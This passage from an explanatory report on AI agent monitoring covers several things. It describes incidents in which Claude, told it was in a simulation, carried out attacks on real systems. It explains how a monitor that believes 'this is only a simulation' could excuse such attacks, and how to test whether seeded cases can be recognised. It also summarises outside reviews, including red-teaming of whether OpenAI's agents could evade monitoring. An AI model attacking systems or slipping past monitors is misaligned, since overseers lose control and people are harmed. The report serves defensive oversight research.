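Agents can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A monitor that read those instructions might also have believed them and excused the attacks. Operators could test for this by showing the monitor two versions of a transcript in which the software's own records show that the systems are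 real, with "this is only a simulation" added to one version.

An operator can test how recognisable its seeded cases are by copying Houston's reward scheme and setting another model to hunt for them. If that model receives an even mix of seeded and real transcripts and sorts only about half correctly, it can't tell them apart. If it gets 80% right, its explanations may reveal clues the operator can remove, although a different model might notice others. Using real incidents instead avoids this problem, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody has already found.

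### What outside reviewers found in 2026

Most published figures on monitors come from the companies that run them, and outsiders have only recently begun to examine the evidence behind those figures. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought it presented the evidence clearly overall. METR (2026) also covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It stated that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

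A later, more critical review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's August argument that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards such as monitoring. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had left out of the public version.

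Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. A more important limitation is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could assess its reasoning but not run the monitor on their own cases.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a review with much deeper access. The reviewers spent three weeks inside OpenAI studying how much of its agents' activity the company monitored and whether agents could evade that monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. Reviewers with that kind of access could also measure a flip rate, using pairs the company has never seen.
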